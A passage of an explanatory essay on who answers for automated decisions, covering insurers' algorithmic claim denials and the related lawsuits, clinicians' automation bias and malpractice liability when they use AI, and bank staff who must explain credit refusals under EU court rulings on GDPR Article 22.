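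Appeals are a safeguard that takes less of doctors' time, since they need to read only the disputed cases. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals unexamined. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in PxDx, said that insurers know many patients will grumble and pay.

### UnitedHealth and the cost of disagreeing

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his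 family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, says internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could still give one patient an extra week, but would have to cut about a week in total from other patients' stays.

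These employees may have known their patients well and had plenty of time, but if the allegation is true, they were not free to act on what they knew. A log of minutes per case would not show this, so although very short reviews can expose a nominal reviewer, longer ones don't prove that a reviewer has real authority. A better sign would be how often patients' stays differed from the predicted length, and what happened to the staff responsible.

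UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which doesn't show whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower.

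### Where the lawsuits stand

Neither court has decided whether the insurers' review was a sham. In the Cigna case, Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 on whether the complaint could proceed, so he had to assume that most of its allegations were true. Under the plaintiffs' health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors used it. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

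Drozd decided one question of fact in Cigna's favor. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, and those three had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again.

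By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a larger class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The UnitedHealth case rests on a similar promise. UnitedHealth told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the surviving claims are that it broke that contract by using AI. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care (*Order on Motion to Compel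 Discovery*, 2026). The company did not have to produce the source code, but the personnel records are probably more useful for establishing who actually made the decisions.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

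Both lawsuits target the companies, not the doctors who signed the refusals. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the employee took the punishment. At Cigna, the doctors' signatures mainly satisfied a rule that a doctor must review each refusal, although the published investigation also named three of the doctors and gave their refusal totals.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is not an algorithm. It also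 covers reviews after treatment.

Other states passed their own versions in 2025. Texas prohibited automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, and Maryland adopted rules similar to California's. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits refusals based solely on an AI-based algorithm. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

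A rule that only required a clinician's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, because denials made through PxDx already had one. California had such a rule before SB 1120. It allowed only a competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna argued in court that it complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims. Drozd read the old rule more strictly, but patients had to sue to get that reading, more than a decade after Cigna adopted PxDx.

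The newer wording would make more difference. A doctor cannot consider a patient's history without opening the file, and signing 50 refusals at once is hard to describe as individual review. Nebraska's version is weaker, since an insurer could say the doctor's approval was a second basis for the refusal, and a list of codes may not count as AI. None of these laws sets a minimum time, so an insurer could still have its doctors open each file for only a few seconds.

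State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare that covered Lokken. The Minnesota court dismissed several of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth for that reason.

Enforcing the existing rules may matter more than adding to them. Cigna's monthly scorecards already recorded how many PxDx claims each doctor had cleared. A state regulator who asked for the scorecards and the doctors' hours could have worked out that almost nobody was reading the files.

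## Doctors who answer for diagnoses made with AI

A radiologist who works with AI is much better placed to review a decision than the doctors who signed Cigna's refusals. The radiologist has the patient's scan, the training to read it and the authority to reject the software's output, and so counts as a real reviewer on most of the six questions. The difficulty is mainly legal. If the radiologist and the software make the same mistake, the patient's claim is usually against the radiologist. If the radiologist wrongly overrules the software, mock jurors judge the mistake more harshly than if no AI had been used.

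### Why claims settle on the doctor

Typically, software reads a patient's electronic records and recommends a treatment, which a clinician accepts or replaces. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, give the example of a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may know little about the data behind it, and so may not realise it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. But under guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS), a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The article compares the clinician to a heat sink, a part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, declared as a competing interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

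An injured patient could sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer, and the claim against the clinician is the easiest to prove. The patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard, a question courts often decide. To win a product liability claim against the developer, the patient needs expensive experts to identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the harm. In England and Wales, the 1987 product liability statute does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware, and under it courts judge a product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates.

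Even when vicarious liability makes the hospital pay the damages, the patient must first prove that the doctor was negligent, and so has a reason to accuse the doctor. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so their hospitals may not have to pay at all, although courts sometimes hold a hospital liable if it presented the doctor as one of its own staff.

The developer can argue that its product only gave advice and that a trained professional made the decision. For this reason, American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to health software. Similarly, they usually let a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. As Lawton and colleagues point out, a system sold as clinical support also reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one sold as a diagnostic tool.

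A clinician who loses in an English court can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but has to show that the developer is liable too. The developer's contract may also exclude such claims. Fotheringham and colleagues conclude that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software.

This is a prediction, since there are few precedents. Radiologists disagree about what to expect. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

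Doctors also tend to blame themselves. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians who develop depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. Some cope by working out what went wrong and changing how they practise. Working this out is harder when nobody can explain the software's error, and the doctor may conclude that not using the AI is safer.

### Whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes

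The developer's argument assumes that a trained professional can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors faulty advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants used a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

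The biases were crude, and one model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heat map highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, but nothing relevant in the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heat maps and 11.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

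These clinicians had an independent basis in every case, and the wrong advice still misled many of them. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (Gotkine, 2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI". The AI can still be useful. If it raises diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 points when it works properly and lowers it by 11.3 when it is biased, it helps on average as long as fewer than about one prediction in five is biased. A hospital could reasonably buy such a system, but not on the assumption that its doctors will catch the errors.

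Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course, which covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points, and since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

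A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors a similar task with ChatGPT-5.1. Some of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on assessments by three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so knowing which answers to doubt helped them in a way their AI training had not.

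Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real systems may not be wrong that often, and radiologists who see more errors might learn to be more careful.

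In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from such errors, using 223 doctors across two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, but the doctors could discover this only from the outcomes.

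In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Among 30 patients labelled less sensitive, that difference would mean about ten fewer treatments and five fewer recoveries.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the 118 doctors rated the drug at 68 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others. This may be partly because the doctors followed the label when deciding whom to treat. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few chances to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

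These doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could be sensible in those conditions. Doctors in a real hospital know much more about each patient, but they seldom make 60 decisions in a row and see the outcome immediately after each one.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules the AI

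Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). The patient in the cancer case later died (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each person read one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI, and then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives AuntMinnie's figures for the share who sided with the patient in each version.

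| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Even without AI, most of the jurors sided with the patient. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on one likely reason. Once somebody points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI flag adds evidence that the abnormality was visible at the time. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could find them.

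When the AI also missed the abnormality, jurors sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was used. When the AI had flagged it, the share siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. This increase may be fair, because an AI flag is a reason to look again, and a doctor who misses a bleed after a warning may be more at fault than one who had no warning. How much more at fault depends on how often the warnings are right, which jurors could not know unless someone told them.

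When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the penalty disappeared in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the share siding with the patient fell by only 5.6 points. With about 136 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. Bernstein suggests that people tend to see AI as "magic", and that seeing an error rate reminds them it can be wrong. That may also be why the 1% figure helped the radiologist, though jurors may instead have reasoned that an abnormality missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

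The same group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist used the AI. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read a version of the brain-bleed story in which the AI had flagged the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the result and again afterwards, even though the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. Participants seem to have judged the radiologist less harshly when there was evidence of an independent judgment. The experiment did not test whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate.

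### The same treatment, with and against the AI

Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI. Courts usually protect doctors who give standard care, so a doctor who followed unusual AI advice would be taking a risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this idea with 2,000 American adults and found little support for it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

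Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or an unusual dose, and an AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

Americans rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised it by 0.29. The AI's support made even more difference to German doctors when the dose was unusual. They rated that dose at about 6.1 with the AI's support and 5.3 without. German lay people rated the unusual dose almost the same either way.

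All these averages are above the middle of the scale, so people generally thought the doctor's decision was defensible. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. The results are less encouraging for a doctor who has good reason to disagree with the AI, because people tended to judge the same dose, with the same outcome, less reasonable when the AI had advised against it.

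### What this does to the decision to disagree

Radiologists often have to overrule AI. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI alone with radiologists using AI to detect bleeds on brain scans. The AI alone detected 95.9% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without one. The radiologists detected 98.9% of bleeds and wrongly reported one in 0.17% of scans without one. The AI had detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed.

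If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the AI would wrongly flag about 114 of every 1,000 scans, and the radiologists would correctly dismiss about 112 of these. They would also miss about one real bleed that the AI had flagged. Nobody sues over the correct dismissals, but Bernstein and Baird's jurors judged this kind of miss most harshly. More than half of the AI's flags would be false, so the 50% figure given to the jurors was realistic.

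A radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is clear can say so or order another scan to be safe. Let q be the chance that the AI is right, s the chance that a missed bleed leads to a trial, J the chance that the radiologist loses, D the radiologist's own loss from losing, and c the cost to the radiologist of arranging another scan. Considering only their own interests, the radiologist orders the scan when

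q × s × J × D > c.

The table uses the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient as J. It also uses three illustrative assumptions: one missed bleed in ten leads to a trial, losing costs the radiologist $100,000 in money and reputation, and arranging another scan takes $60 worth of their time.

| What jurors hear about a missed brain bleed | J | Chance of a bleed above which another scan pays |
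|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 1.07% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 0.82% |
| AI flagged it; half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 1.23% |
| AI flagged it; radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% | 1.13% |

In the example, about one in 113 dismissed flags (0.9%) is a real bleed. A radiologist who expects jurors to hear only that the AI flagged the scan would order another scan every time. In the other three rows, they would trust their own reading. The dollar figures are invented, but the jury results alone imply that a recorded AI flag lowers the threshold for ordering another scan by about 23%, whatever a trial or a scan costs. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but settlements partly reflect what lawyers expect a jury to do.

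Ordering another scan can be a reasonable decision. At an assumed $500 each, 113 scans would cost $56,500 for each extra bleed found, provided the new scans find them. That may well be worth paying to prevent permanent brain damage, but not to find something minor. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit may not make this distinction. Penn State quotes Baird's warning that the patient bears the burden, through anxiety and further tests. If fear of liability led radiologists to defer to every flag, they would be reviewers in name only, and the hospital would lose their main contribution in this example, which is to dismiss 112 false alarms.

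Lawton and colleagues propose that AI systems stop recommending decisions. The diabetes system could instead predict how each treatment would affect a patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient would choose. They think doctors would be more willing to accept liability for decisions they understood and controlled. They consider most current radiology systems similar to this model, because these highlight suspicious areas and leave the report to the radiologist. In the mock trials, however, even a flag counted against a radiologist who disagreed with it.

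### Exempting doctors

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party pay another's legal costs. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients.

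Doctors usually can't inspect the AI software they use, and experiments show that they often fail to notice when it is wrong. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas argue that doctors are in a "no-win" position, because employers expect them to rely on opaque tools and still hold them fully accountable. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025), one of the researchers, Christopher Myers, compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

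The main objection to exempting doctors from liability is that they would have less reason to be careful if they could not be sued. This wouldn't matter for a liability servant, who cannot spot the error anyway, but a radiologist often can. Doctors would still have professional pride and a licence to protect, but they would lose one reason to check the AI when they already seem to trust AI too much.

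An exemption could also make it riskier for doctors to disagree with an AI. If it covered only harm caused by an AI product, it might protect a doctor who followed bad advice but not one who overruled good advice. In the brain-bleed study, 50% of jurors sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, and 72.9% when only the radiologist missed it, a gap of about 23 points. If the law exempted the radiologist when both missed it, the gap would grow to about 73 points, and agreeing with the AI would become by far the safest choice. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting any doctor who recorded a careful judgment before seeing the AI's output, whether or not they then followed the AI.

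Some of the AMA's other demands may do more good. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that it wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Error rates strongly influenced jurors in the brain-bleed case, and doctors could also use them to decide which flags to doubt. Disclosure would help careful doctors defend themselves without protecting careless ones.

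### Sharing the cost or moving it to the hospital

Another possibility is to pay injured patients without first deciding which individual was at fault. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through insurance that covers harm related to AI. If premiums rose with the number of claims against each product, developers would have a financial reason to fix defects. Doctors would have less to fear from a single mistake, although employers and licensing bodies would still have to deal with negligence.

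Making the hospital directly liable would put the cost closer to the people who make the choices that these experiments found to matter. The hospital chooses the AI system, decides how long doctors have for each scan, and can require them to read it before they see the AI's result. It can also measure the system's error rate on its own patients, which no radiologist can do from one scan. Reading each scan twice takes time, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) Bernstein says each practice must weigh this against its legal risk. If the hospital pays for both the extra time and the missed bleeds, it has a reason to weigh them properly.

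Hospitals might still choose badly. A hospital that is paid for every scan has little reason to discourage unnecessary scans, unlike one with a fixed budget. A hospital could also protect itself by ordering its doctors to follow the AI, which would leave patients without a doctor's independent judgment.

A few developers already accept liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics sells a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The company carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes.

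## Bank staff who must explain refusals they did not decide

Unlike a radiologist, who can reject the software's finding, some loan officers cannot overrule their bank's software. It approves or refuses the loan, and they explain the result to the customer. They often know the customer's circumstances, whereas Cigna's doctors had formal authority over each claim but knew next to nothing about the patient. A loan officer is unlikely to pay damages or lose a licence over a refusal, but still bears the burden of answerability, because the customer wants reasons and nobody else is there to give them.

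### The person the customer asks

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in their jobs. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which software scheduled their work or recommended decisions. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the person's workplace, where the person also demonstrated the system. By comparing who made each decision with who had to justify it, Lee and colleagues identified three roles for the AI.

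| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who has to justify the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | The worker | Software flags a possible problem on a scan |
| Arbiter | The AI | The worker, to the customer | Software refuses a loan |
| Manager | The AI, by default | Any worker who departs from the output | Software recommends a job candidate |

All five bank employees worked with an arbiter. Lee and colleagues call these employees "explainers-of-record", people who answer on an institution's behalf for a decision its software made. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said a 21-year-old banker. A loan officer described software that returned only "no" or "refer with caution". When two friends in very similar situations applied, the software approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologize to the second.

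Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. From experience, they thought the system's assessments of these customers were wrong, but they had few ways to add the missing context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this gap "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI. A milder form occurs when workers are formally free to disagree with the AI. A recruiting director said that once the AI has recommended a candidate, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The naviHealth staff allegedly faced a similar deterrent, because they risked discipline for departing from predicted lengths of stay.

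The study had only 16 participants, so it can show that this position exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. The participants in each role came almost entirely from one industry, so some of what the bank employees described may be due to banking and not to the AI's role. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the executives who chose the systems. The executives might have had good reasons for limiting discretion, such as the risk that two officers who decide for themselves will treat identical applicants differently.

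### Inventing a reason

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. Their Harvard Business Review article, *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), describes what the bank's loan officers did. The bank had fully automated its loan approvals. Officers could not override the system, but they still had to justify its decisions to customers.

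The system gave the officers a few bullet points for each refusal, which often made little sense to them. It might list an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Officers feared they would lose their standing as experts if they admitted their confusion, so they gave reasons that would have been normal before the bank adopted the AI, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds because of inflation. They did this even when the AI had applied different rules.

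The researchers call this masking, and it often failed. Customers left confused because the reasons they were given did not match their finances. Several noticed that the officer was unsure, and some moved to another bank.

A plausible false reason could do more damage than an obviously confused one. A customer who believes it may spend months repairing a credit history that was never the problem, and will not think to ask about the software. The bank also loses a chance to learn that its system is producing strange refusals. The officers bear some responsibility for misleading customers because they chose what to say, even though they did not choose the refusals. "I can't tell you why" would have been honest, though an employee would need a manager's backing to say it several times a week.

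Masking is not the only response to this kind of system. At a global consumer goods company that the same researchers studied from 2018 to 2022, recruiters enthusiastically adopted an AI tool that predicted how suitable candidates were. The researchers think employees' reactions depend largely on whom they answer to and whom they have to convince.

### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a credit score and another grants or refuses the loan. Each can then say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether a person will repay a loan.

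In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The state's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

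Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

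Three conditions had to hold for the prohibition to cover SCHUFA's score. First, there had to be a decision. The GDPR does not define that word, so the CJEU read it broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision had to be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was. Third, it had to affect OQ significantly. For this, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

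The court supported this reading with a practical argument. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain but generally could not, because it does not have the information, so an applicant with a right to an explanation would be unable to get one.

### What the judgment changes for the loan officer

Since the SCHUFA judgment, a nominal human decision at the lender does not exempt a credit score from Article 22. The court considered how far the score determined the outcome, and did not need to know how long bank staff had spent on the file or what they were thinking. A regulator could make the same assessment using a bank's own records of scores and refusals.

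This moves some of the legal duty to explain towards the company that has the information, but the customer will still ask the loan officer.

The court did not specify what counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that its conclusion depends on the factual finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. If a bank refused 70% of applicants with low scores, the conclusion might be different. A bank could also lower its refusal rate by approving a few low scorers at random, without its officers reading any application more carefully.

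The argument about missing information is also weaker when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision, since it can explain both. If its employees cannot override the system, as at the German bank, Article 22 should apply anyway because no human is involved in the decision. If they can override it but rarely do, it is less clear whether their involvement is enough to prevent Article 22 from applying. The court's broad definition of a decision suggests that the score itself could still count as a decision.

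It is also unclear who should intervene when an applicant asks for a human to review the decision. Article 22 puts that duty on the organisation responsible for the automated decision, which in OQ's case would presumably be SCHUFA. A SCHUFA employee could correct a mistaken entry but could not grant the loan. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to rule on whether German law provides a valid exemption. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts that it does, because the German law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

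### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the law by failing to explain the assessment properly. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what a proper explanation would contain.

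According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

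The bank employees in the American study wanted something very close to an explanation of how different data would change the result. "Which levers do I need to pull?" asked the 21-year-old banker, who wanted to help refused applicants qualify. In a separate design exercise, the finance workers produced explanations for customers, some of which showed what changes would lead to approval. The German officers' invented reasons would fail the court's test because they did not describe the rules the system had applied.

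However, this right belongs to the customer. The judgment does not entitle an employee to see the explanation before the meeting, or at all. A bank that sends the explanation by letter to customers who ask may meet its legal duty without informing its loan officers.

### A proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed since these judgments, but it may. It makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and an applicant can argue that automation was unnecessary if an employee could have made the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rule out that argument as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data laws. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* lists this among the proposed GDPR changes.

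An early compromise draft by the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But an explanatory passage in a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) accepts the Commission's main point, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The Council agreed its position on the whole package in October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate.

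If the change becomes law, lenders will have less reason to keep a nominal decision-maker. Customers will still want to talk to somebody, so the number of employees explaining refusals may not fall. The right to ask for human intervention would become more important, but it does little for an applicant if the person who intervenes cannot change the decision. The EU's AI Act and some American state laws have their own rules on human review.

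### Better explanations and the power to say yes

Lee and colleagues recommend giving employees explanations they can pass on to customers and a way to correct a decision when the system has missed something. These remedies solve different problems. A good explanation lets an officer be honest, and it helps customers who can do something about the reason for the refusal. It does little for someone who went bankrupt after a flood, because the refusal may be a mistake even if the explanation is accurate.

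In the earlier calculation of when careful reading is worthwhile, a better explanation raises the chance of finding an error (d), and the power to override raises the chance of correcting it (a).

Employees may also ignore explanations. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people played lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why the AI considered one borrower riskier than another. Staff who have to face the borrower probably have more reason to look at the explanation.

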